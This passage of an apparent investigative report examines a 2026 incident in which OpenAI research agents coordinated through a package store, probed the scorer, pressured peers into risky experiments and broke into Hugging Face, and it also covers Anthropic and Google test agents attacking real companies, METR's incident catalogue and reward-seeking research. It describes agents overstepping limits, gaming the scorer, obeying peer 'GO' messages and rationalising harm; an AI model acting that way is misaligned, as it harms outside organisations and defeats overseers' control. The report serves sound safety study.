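The last figure is probably too low, because agents sometimes put an assignment inside a message that opened as a reply. Sharing was still almost ten times as common as coordination. The board worked mostly as a forum, though some members appointed themselves managers. Nobody had given PHASEONE-big any authority, and other agents could ignore its assignments.

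### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

The agents could write only in folder names, which had a limited length. To send a file, an agent cut it into pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files spread over about 1.05 million entries, an average of roughly 180 entries per file.

This made the board hard to read. By the evening of 9 July its main list had grown to 14 megabytes, and an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, made an inbox and asked others to post there. The first reply came five hours after that. The idea then spread. One agent looked into another's inbox, reasoned that its own would be quicker to read than the main list, and made one that eventually held 124 entries.

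Agents also needed to avoid interfering with one another's work. Only the agent that "owned" a shared file was supposed to change it. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, and VETO to block a proposal. When JAN183411 was preparing to copy a dataset from Hugging Face, it asked the swarm to hold, and other agents reasoned that they should respect the request. Another agent asked for consent before emailing a dataset's owner, received a veto and dropped the idea.

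In another case, a team had placed a file in the store's cache, where the store keeps copies of things it has fetched. The file disappeared, and its owner, B, did not answer. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner should write. D looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed it. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

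All this depended on agents being who they said they were, but anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had posted under another agent's name by mistake and set off an action nobody wanted. Within the hour, an agent called CDA23 was signing its messages cryptographically. Only an agent's secret key can produce a valid signature, which anyone can check with a matching key that the agent publishes.

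Eighteen other agents published keys over the next two and a half hours, and the 19 together signed 429 messages that day. A signature proved only that a message came from whoever had published the key, but that was enough to prevent a repeat of the accident. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

The agents developed these conventions in under five days, without any person asking for them. Inboxes, file owners and digital signatures are ordinary tools of software work that the models would have known from their training. The agents recognised which tool fitted a problem and copied one another's use of it. Adoption was patchy, and only 19 of the 1,200 agents had keys.

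### Experiments that put an agent's own task at risk

An agent that crashes its own sandbox learns little because its run is over, but other agents can learn from the crash if they know what it was about to try. Many of the board's projects relied on agents willing to be the test case.

In an early example on 9 July, an agent called 10147 reported that its sandbox had crashed and gone back to an earlier state, and that the program it was supposed to attack seemed to have restarted too. Other agents wanted to cause such resets on purpose, hoping that a restarting program might load an easier version they had prepared. One urged agent 53927, which had little budget left, to back up its notes and then try a risky method. Agent 53927 agreed, announced the experiment and promised to report the result, but never did. Within ten minutes other agents were posting warnings not to repeat the test,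 and 53927's record ends right after the test.

PHASEONE-big later made this more systematic by assigning long-running agents as "recruiters", which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and talked them into experiments.

KAM1196A had promised to disable the program it was meant to attack, to see whether the store would supply a replacement. If none arrived, it would almost certainly fail its task. When the time came, it tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. An agent called ARVO36861B pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the result would "save hundreds" of others. KAM1196A reasoned that although its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, fairness and the value to the group favoured going ahead. It ended with "We'll honor." Wijk and colleagues think it probably carried out the experiment,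 but did not confirm this.

The argument that persuaded KAM1196A was false. A poisoned agent was one that had seen its correct flag. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted that flag, so the agents that thought they had nothing to lose could have passed at once.

### What one agent probably could not have done

The clearest example concerns the scorer, which runs only after an agent submits its answer. Submitting ends the run, so an agent working alone can never watch the scorer. An agent called 49903 realised that the board offered a way around this. Before submitting, an agent could leave behind a small program that would post to the board when something read the agent's flag.

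Several agents tried this on 9 July. Some set off their own alarms and apologised to the board. A few got real signals, but these showed only that something had read the flag. Agent 49903 prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission, then removed it minutes before the end. It had estimated the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20% and the chance that the experiment would help at under 5%.

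The project then lapsed until PHASEONE-big put new agents in charge of it and had them recruit volunteers. Attempts on 10 July failed. On 11 July an agent called URI23816B, with technical help from at least half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that starts the scorer.

That was a small gain for two days' work, but a single agent could not have achieved it, however capable or long-running, because it would have stopped running before the information arrived.

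Agents also built easier versions of many of the programs they had to attack, and placed substitutes in the store's cache. OpenAI found no sign that any other task loaded one. The agents also shared tools for altering the records of their own actions and set up automatic monitoring of resets. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have achieved these things alone, though they say this is hard to judge without further experiments.

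The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence for what a group adds, because the same agent, 38148c, found both the leaked tokens and the first serious flaw, and it might have got further alone with enough time. The board added speed and numbers. Hugging Face's internal credentials were on the board 26 minutes after the first leak, and hundreds of agents could then try different next steps at once. In a conference talk that Willison quotes, OpenAI said the agents did something similar when they later moved through its own systems, sharing credentials and techniques on the board and working in parallel to move quickly.

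The board also kept information that individual runs would have lost. A reset could erase an agent's recent memory but not its messages, and one agent found posts of its own that it did not remember writing. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, which required no direct contact between the two groups.

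### Where the coordination failed

Agents often got in one another's way. One ran so many processes on Hugging Face's servers that it blocked another's work, and it ignored requests to pause. Another found that somebody had changed files it had asked others to leave alone, and called the culprit "reckless or malign", in Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase.

The veto system also did not always give agents time to object. One agent announced a high-stakes step, said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, waited about 40 seconds, and took the silence as consent. Most agents could not have read the message in that time, let alone answered it.

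By contrast, agents gave GO messages more weight than they deserved. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, recognising that its instructions did not allow this. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if someone with authority had approved.

Agents formed a series of mistaken theories about the resets. They first blamed memory shortages, until others reported resets with hardly any memory in use. One agent then claimed that resets came at regular intervals and told the team working on replacement programs to prepare for the next wave. The wave did not arrive on time, and others quickly rejected the theory. PHASEONE-big put an agent in charge of the question, but it made little progress, and large waves around midnight on 11 July caught the agents unprepared. Even after that, an agent thought it had found a new pattern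 and persuaded others to rush their experiments before the next wave, which came much later than it had predicted. Finally, an agent called NEWSIG built a working monitoring system, which seems to have revealed one minor detail of how resets worked.

The agents could test those theories against each new reset, but they had no way to test their mistaken belief about the scorer. An agent's run ended when it submitted, so it never learned its score and could not tell the others that a calculated flag had been enough. New arrivals took the belief from the board as established fact, as PHASEONE-big did from its predecessor's notes.

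This failure wasted by far the most effort. The agents had a way to calculate their flags by the night of 8 July, but on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, largely to learn how to deceive a check that did not exist. OpenAI concluded that they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

So the group was good at finding and sharing information, but much worse at deciding what was worth doing. Its size is therefore a limited guide to its power, because hundreds of agents were working hard on a problem they didn't have. Their poor judgment is less reassuring about safety, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the agents had a sound reason for it, and a group that understood its task might have wasted less time.

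### How the investigators pieced this together

Nearly everything known about the agents' conversations comes from Wijk and colleagues. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and put the set's coverage at about 30%.

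On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators again picked 100 messages at random. This time they found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, and the likely source of nearly all the rest. They estimate the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The large counts are therefore fairly reliable for the period the investigation covered, which OpenAI set as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts do come from that week. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or what the agents did inside OpenAI's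 own systems after 13 July.

The investigators could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted, so they could not repeat any of the episodes or test what the model would have done without a message board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from redactions they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

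They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge thinking about how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

The most serious limitation is that AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets.

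GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they worry that it made the agents' coordination sound more impressive than it was. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

This affects some claims more than others. The board itself shows how many messages there were and that mailboxes and signatures existed. Accounts of why one agent deferred to another, or how far a coordinator directed the rest, depend much more on what an AI model selected and how it summarised it.

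Some evidence also comes from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, also with the help of AI agents. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials OpenAI's agents had taken, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response. Hugging Face's records can be used to check what the agents did to its servers, but not what they said to one another, because that conversation took place in OpenAI's package store.

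## Why agents meant to work alone cooperated

OpenAI had not asked the ExploitGym agents to work together and had meant to keep them apart. It blames four kinds of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Most of the evidence about causes comes from the company, because its agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

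Reward hacking and persistence can explain why an agent looked for a way around its task, but not why it then spent part of its budget helping other agents.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Even if agents discussed all 198, they discussed only about 15 of the other 700. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

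Some of that difference arises because an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so it has fewer hours to come across a message board. But the agents' reasoning suggests that impossible tasks were also a cause. PHASEONE10841 posted its request for help after concluding that its bug could not give it the flag.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators think that roughly 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that were unsolved. If the estimate is right, models had already given correct answers to at least 70 tasks with no legitimate solution, which was possible because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. The estimate could also be too high, and some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible.

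OpenAI had accidentally given agents impossible tasks during training. On 8 May, according to its technical report, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but could not open them because it had no internet access. It spent a long time looking for another way to get them. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, leaving a file there. Four days later, an agent in a similar position wrote the note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI says faulty settings and unstable systems make such tasks hard to avoid in training runs of this size.

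The benchmark's subject also mattered. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents attacking existing software often think of downloading a different version of it, which leads them to the package store. An agent stuck on an impossible essay question would have had less reason to search there.

### Budgets of several days

OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its public products allow, to measure the most its models could do. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board.

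A longer run could have this effect without any change in the agent's character. If an agent stuck on its task has a 1% chance of noticing the board each hour, its chance of noticing it is about 5% over five hours and about 63% over a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A large budget also gives an agent time to run out of sensible ideas and try worse ones, which OpenAI says some agents did.

The internal research model was also unusually persistent. OpenAI had trained it to keep trying, and its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. The scorer checked for a flag, so an agent that correctly reported that a task was impossible would have failed just like one that did nothing. OpenAI now says it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

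### What training had reinforced

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time. The site had no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine it was running on, found that it had far more control over the machine than it should have, and used that control to change the time. It received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

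Complicated cheating grew more common during one of the training runs behind the internal research model, and most of it was probing like this. OpenAI measured the rise by searching past transcripts, and it had tuned the search to catch the behaviour it had just seen in July. The tuning made the search better at finding these cases, but OpenAI did not compare the trend with that of a model trained without faulty tasks. The rise is therefore good evidence that the habit grew during training, but weaker evidence of how much any one kind of task contributed.

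OpenAI mainly attributes the cooperation, as distinct from the cheating, to training tasks in which it gives its models a collaboration tool. An agent can use the tool to start helpers, hand them parts of the job and exchange messages with them. The company thinks its agents generalised from this, learning that working with other agents helps. In rare cases, they found other channels when the tool was switched off, and training then reinforced that as well.

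OpenAI's published figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training seems to have made the exchanges more substantial, perhaps because useful messages were the ones that led to reward.

A simpler possible explanation is that the internal research model learned to use the package store as a message board directly, rather than generalising from the official collaboration tool. Agents were already using the store this way during the weeks when the model was in training. OpenAI mentions both the tool and the message board but does not separate their effects. Researchers could separate them by training one model with the tool and another without it, in sandboxes that share nothing.

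### How a habit can spread when nobody rewards it

OpenAI did not set out to reward notes between agents. A habit can still become more common if it tends to occur in attempts that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's frequency changes under selection. In its simplest form, for a trait that passes on unchanged, it is

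change in the trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) ÷ average reward

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait score above average. In an invented example, the agent leaves a note for others in 10% of attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 30% of the time. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.027. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives the increase in the share of attempts with notes, about 0.08, so the share rises from 10% to 18%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 31% after the second round and 47% after the third.

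Real training moves in much smaller steps, but the direction is the same. Training can also make the notes more common even if they didn't cause the successes. For example, the most persistent attempts might succeed more often and also leave more notes. The notes would then become more common along with the persistence, as a neutral gene can spread because it sits beside a useful one. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They found that the equation's estimates closely matched how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning.

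Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has a similar aim. Teun van der Weij wrote it with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that spreading the same amount of computing over a wider variety of tasks will favour strategies that work across many of them. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis about one such strategy, working out what earns reward and doing it.

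A trick that works only in one boat-racing game is useless in other training tasks, so varied training discourages it. Asking another agent for a missing file could help with a spreadsheet, a protein database or a cybersecurity test, so it seems to be the kind of general strategy that varied training would favour. However, the paper's own example of such a strategy is reward-seeking, not cooperation.

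### Agents that aim at the scorer

The agents on the board spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a disposition that would produce this sort of behaviour. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's actions depend on what it believes its grader (this report's "scorer") rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary use because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader acts the same as one that aims to please the developers.

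To change what the model believed, the researchers took a saved version of OpenAI's o3 and trained two copies of it on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

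In a version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap due to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend, on average, across 14 coding tests in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers.

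They also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. On average, the ordinary model shifted 33 points towards the grader's preference, while a version with extra training in reward hacking shifted 86 points. Learning to cheat on some tests had made the second version far more responsive to graders in general.

The o3 versions came from a training run with no safety training, so the numbers don't apply to the product that OpenAI released. The effect also may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This is evidence against assuming that any reinforcement learning will produce reward-seeking, but it does not overturn the o3 result, because Olmo 3 was trained differently.

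Reward-seeking would help to explain the cooperation, although Højmark and colleagues did not measure cooperation. Agents that have to break into different programs have little use for each other's methods, but they can all use information about the scorer. If every agent's real aim is to find out what the scorer accepts, hundreds of agents with different tasks have the same problem.

### Taking instructions from other agents

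In OpenAI's clearest example of an agent adopting another's goal, the agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's (HF) systems. It reasoned, correctly, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." Then a peer sent it a GO message. The agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and obeyed.

An OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training for collaboration could explain why agents treated such messages as instructions. When an agent uses the official tool, a message from another agent is often an instruction it should follow. On the message board, an agent would have had to recognise that the same kind of message came from an unfamiliar agent with a different task. OpenAI says it is now building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

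An agent could also use other agents' behaviour as an excuse. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

But most agents did not need an order to join the attack. An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined, and found that only 25 had a direct assignment or a division of labour among their reasons. A few agents refused. One looked at the board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and decided, "We won't." Another declined because what it saw was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

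Agents running on the two models also seem to have joined the attack at different rates. A search for agents that had interacted with the board found 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol accounted for about 10% of these agents but about 5% of the attackers. By these rough figures, around 60% of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with around 30% of Sol's. The reason may be differences in training, in budgets or in when the agents arrived. Some agents joined while running on Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, so the internal model's special training cannot have been necessary for an agent to take part.

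### The same test with production instructions

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any task) and harness (the program that runs the agent's loop). The baseline was the short, generic instructions OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The company's technical report gives a drop of the same size for the setup of Codex, its coding product, and describes those experiments as preliminary.

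This is good evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on an agent's surroundings. Models that would attack infrastructure under one set of instructions mostly did not do so under another, without OpenAI having to retrain them. It also means July's events are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT would do such things for an ordinary customer.

The comparison is weaker evidence about cooperation, because the test counted attacks on infrastructure, not messages between agents. An agent with production instructions might or might not still swap answers with its peers. The comparison also changed both the instructions and the harness, so it can't show which mattered.

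A hundredfold drop can still leave enough agents to matter, depending on the starting number. If 5% of 20,000 agents would compromise infrastructure, a hundredfold drop reduces that group from 1,000 to ten. On a shared message board, one may be enough, since the others can copy its method. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI has noted that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of some alignment tests.

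### When sharing pays

Whether an agent has reason to help another depends on both agents' goals. Suppose that A and B are copies of one model, with different tasks but the same obstacle, such as a scorer they don't understand. Each has a 10% chance of passing if it works alone. Getting the other's findings adds 20 percentage points. Writing up its own findings uses some of an agent's budget and lowers its chance by 2 points. These numbers are invented. Each cell gives A's chance of passing, then B's.

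| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 28%, 28% | 8%, 30% |
| **A keeps quiet** | 30%, 8% | 10%, 10% |

If A cares only about its own score, it should keep quiet. It gets 30% instead of 28% if B shares, and 10% instead of 8% if B does not. B is in the same position, so both keep quiet and get 10%, although both would have got 28% by sharing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and having the same weights does not by itself lead the agents to share.

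Sharing makes sense for an agent that cares even a little about the other agent's success. If A loses 2 points by sharing and B gains 20, sharing is worthwhile for A when it values B's success at more than a tenth of its own. The threshold is far lower on a message board, where one post can help a hundred readers and A still loses only 2 points. It falls to zero for an agent that thinks it has already failed. For example, an agent called EARLY-big still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run early for the sake of an experiment. It believed that the scorer would reject it anyway, and concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

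A selfish agent might also share hoping to get something back. OpenAI found agents that offered their expertise in exchange for help, and agents on a board that runs for days have time to return a favour.

Copies of the same model have another possible reason to cooperate. If A knows that B runs on the same model and faces the same choice, it can expect B to decide as it does. A then only has to compare 28% each with 10% each, and sharing is better even if A is selfish. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because A's choice does not cause B's.

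The July agents usually posted what they found, with no clear benefit to their own task. Selfish players in this table would read the board and contribute nothing, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of that. One agent asked itself whether a peer's success would improve its own score, then decided to help because it would be altruistic and it had budget to spare. This behavior fits an agent that gives some weight to its peers' success. It also fits an agent with a trained habit of collaborating, which would have shared whether or not it had worked out the payoffs.

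Now suppose that A and B work for rival companies bidding for the same contract, each with a 50% chance of winning. An agent that reveals what it knows about the contract lowers its own company's chance by 20 percentage points and raises its rival's by the same amount.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 50%, 50% | 30%, 70% |
| **A keeps quiet** | 70%, 30% | 50%, 50% |

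Each agent again does better by keeping quiet, but this time the pair loses nothing by it, because their two chances always add up to 100%. Even an agent that cared equally about both companies would have no reason to share, and this would still be true if A and B had identical weights.

Most pairs of agents with different owners fall somewhere between these tables. Agents bidding against each other could still help each other get past a website that blocks them both. A swarm of agents with many owners would need a common interest like this that outweighed the owners' conflicting interests.

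### Experiments with prices and repeated games

Competing shops want to win customers from each other, but they all benefit from high prices. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested AI agents in this situation in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). In their main experiment, two agents running on GPT-4 each set one seller's prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and could write notes to itself but not to its rival. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

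Prices settled above the level that competition would produce. How far above depended on small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a rival would sell more. The agents' notes suggested they were wary of starting a price war. So two agents with different owners can end up acting together without exchanging a message, as long as each can see what the other does and both gain from restraint.

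In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues paired several models with one another, including models from different developers, in simple two-player games of ten rounds each. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it once, even if that player cooperated from then on. It also did badly in a game where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, so the sensible solution is to take turns. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

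Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, which were far less capable than those of 2026. The agents also played games with fixed rules and visible payoffs, whereas the agents in July had to discover that there were others to cooperate with. The results are most useful as a warning against treating cooperation as a fixed property of a model, since GPT-4 showed restraint in a market but, in a prisoner's dilemma, never cooperated again after the other player defected.

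The two OpenAI models on the July board are more recent evidence that agents can cooperate without identical weights. But those agents shared a developer, a benchmark and an imagined scorer to get past, so they are much closer to the first table than to the second.

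## Other documented cases of agents leaving their task

The agents on OpenAI's message board left their task as a group, but in the best-documented cases at other AI companies, single agents broke into real systems, apparently without contact with one another. Agents can therefore break the limits set for them without the coordination that made the July attack unusual.

### Anthropic's tests and three real organisations

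On 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, the model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

All six agents were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym, but from a machine on a made-up network. Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, supplied the exercises. Anthropic told the agents in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The agents therefore broke no written rule when they attacked outsiders. Nobody had written one, because Anthropic and Irregular both thought the agents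 could not reach the internet.

| Model | How it came to attack a real organisation | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The made-up target had the same name as a real website | Took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs, and carried on |
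| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the agent used credentials from one company to get further into its infrastructure | Suspected that the internet was real, then decided it was not |
| An internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the intended one | Broke into one company's web application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

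Publishing the package took the most effort. The agent had found a setup document in the exercise with instructions for new employees to install a package that did not exist, and it decided to publish one under that name. It needed an email address to open an account on the registry, and it thought it needed a phone number to get an email address. It tried several ways of paying for a number, all of which failed, and eventually found a free email provider that worked.

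Early in the run, the agent reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then talked itself out of this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them.

The figure of 15 refers to machines that downloaded and ran the package, not organisations the agent chose to attack. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent obtained the company's credentials this way, although it had not known the company existed. The registry's own security systems removed the package after about an hour.

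Anthropic describes no contact among the six runs. Four of them attacked the same company because they had the same exercise, which happened to use that company's name. In the company's server logs, the break-ins could easily have looked like one coordinated attack.

The earliest incidents date from April, so about three months passed before Anthropic noticed. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

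Anthropic and Irregular established these facts themselves, and Anthropic was planning an independent review by METR. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. By 31 August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it also saw motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as alignment problems. The later view fits the evidence better because, although a false belief can explain how the Opus 4.7 runs began, those agents continued after they had recognised that the system was real.

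Only the newest of the three models stopped on its own. Anthropic notes that this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but a single run of that model is very weak evidence.

### Google's tests and the same faulty setup

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's models had broken into three companies' systems in May, in tests that Irregular was also running. The Gemini model had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software, and the company again shared its name with a real one. The model had internet access that it was not supposed to have.

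In one of the three cases, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it found credentials in a public repository. It stopped when it identified its targets as real companies, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that it took no information from them. Sabin mentions no other agents.

The evidence for this case is thinner than for Anthropic's. The Wall Street Journal found the story, and Google confirmed it on 18 September with a short statement from Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering. She said her team had contacted the affected companies and its testing partner had changed its procedures. Irregular told Axios that it had notified the AI companies in late July, so Google had known for about seven weeks when it confirmed the story.

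The two companies' incidents are not independent. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario", and are not materially separate incidents. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report that its three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios, unless Irregular and Anthropic use "scenario" differently. Either way, one testing firm's mistake exposed the models of several developers, and Sabin mentions similar breaches involving models from OpenAI and Meta.

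The shared mistake allows a rough comparison. It gave models from Anthropic and Google much the same opportunity, and both used it to attack strangers' computers. Persistence on a hard task, with little regard for who owns the computers involved, is therefore not unique to how OpenAI trains its models. Neither company reported agents leaving one another messages, though Anthropic's Mythos 5 did help later runs of itself in the UK institute's tests.

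### METR's 44 incidents

METR, which helped investigate the July attack, had been collecting cases before the summer. It published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after assessing the AI agents that companies were using internally in February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The report's accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

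METR drew the cases from three sources:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of what the companies' models could do;
- 24 came from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search;
- two came from companies that shared them anonymously.

The 24 public cases involved different tasks, and METR believes that most happened during real use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists agents that escaped sandboxes, gave themselves more access than they were meant to have, made up results, or tried to cover their tracks.

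METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. It found both in 25 of the 44 cases. In five cases, the deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the record of its actions, so METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44.

Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made the finer distinctions within METR's four severity levels. Seven of the cases come from the document Anthropic published about Opus 4.7 itself. METR has released its scoring rules and instructions, so others can check whether the model was lenient.

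It is unclear how many of the 44 cases involved more than one agent. The catalogue gives no count, and neither of METR's two scores measures this. The Decoder reports that METR later said, in July, that a proper investigation of an incident should establish whether different instances had colluded. METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, which Wijk and colleagues could not do with the main model in August.

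The catalogue also cannot show how often agents misbehave. METR's tests produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, but it kept only those that looked most interesting after a quick review. Including them all would have brought the total above 120. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. METR could only include cases that a company had described in enough detail, and a company that published nothing would have contributed none, so Anthropic's large share does not show whether its agents misbehave more than others.

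### Moltbook, where agents met by design

Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, opened Moltbook in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents would post and humans would only watch. Users told the agents they ran at home to join and take part. Most of these agents were built with a free program called OpenClaw. The agents crossed no limit by talking to one another, because that was their task.

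Within days, Moltbook posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or declare hostility to humanity had attracted worldwide attention, but they were much weaker evidence of agents organising themselves than they appeared to be. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the site had left its database open to anyone. The records listed about 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. The site also had no way of checking that an "agent" was an AI model, so a person could post as one.

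In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to measure how much of the activity on Moltbook was prompted by people. An OpenClaw agent left to itself checks for things to do at regular intervals, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced. A person who keeps stepping in will make the spacing less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

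Suppose one account's posts are 4, 4 and 4 hours apart, and another's are 1, 1 and 10 hours apart. Both gaps average four hours, but the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0 for the first account and about 1.06 (4.24 divided by 4) for the second. The second account's uneven timing suggests that somebody was intervening.

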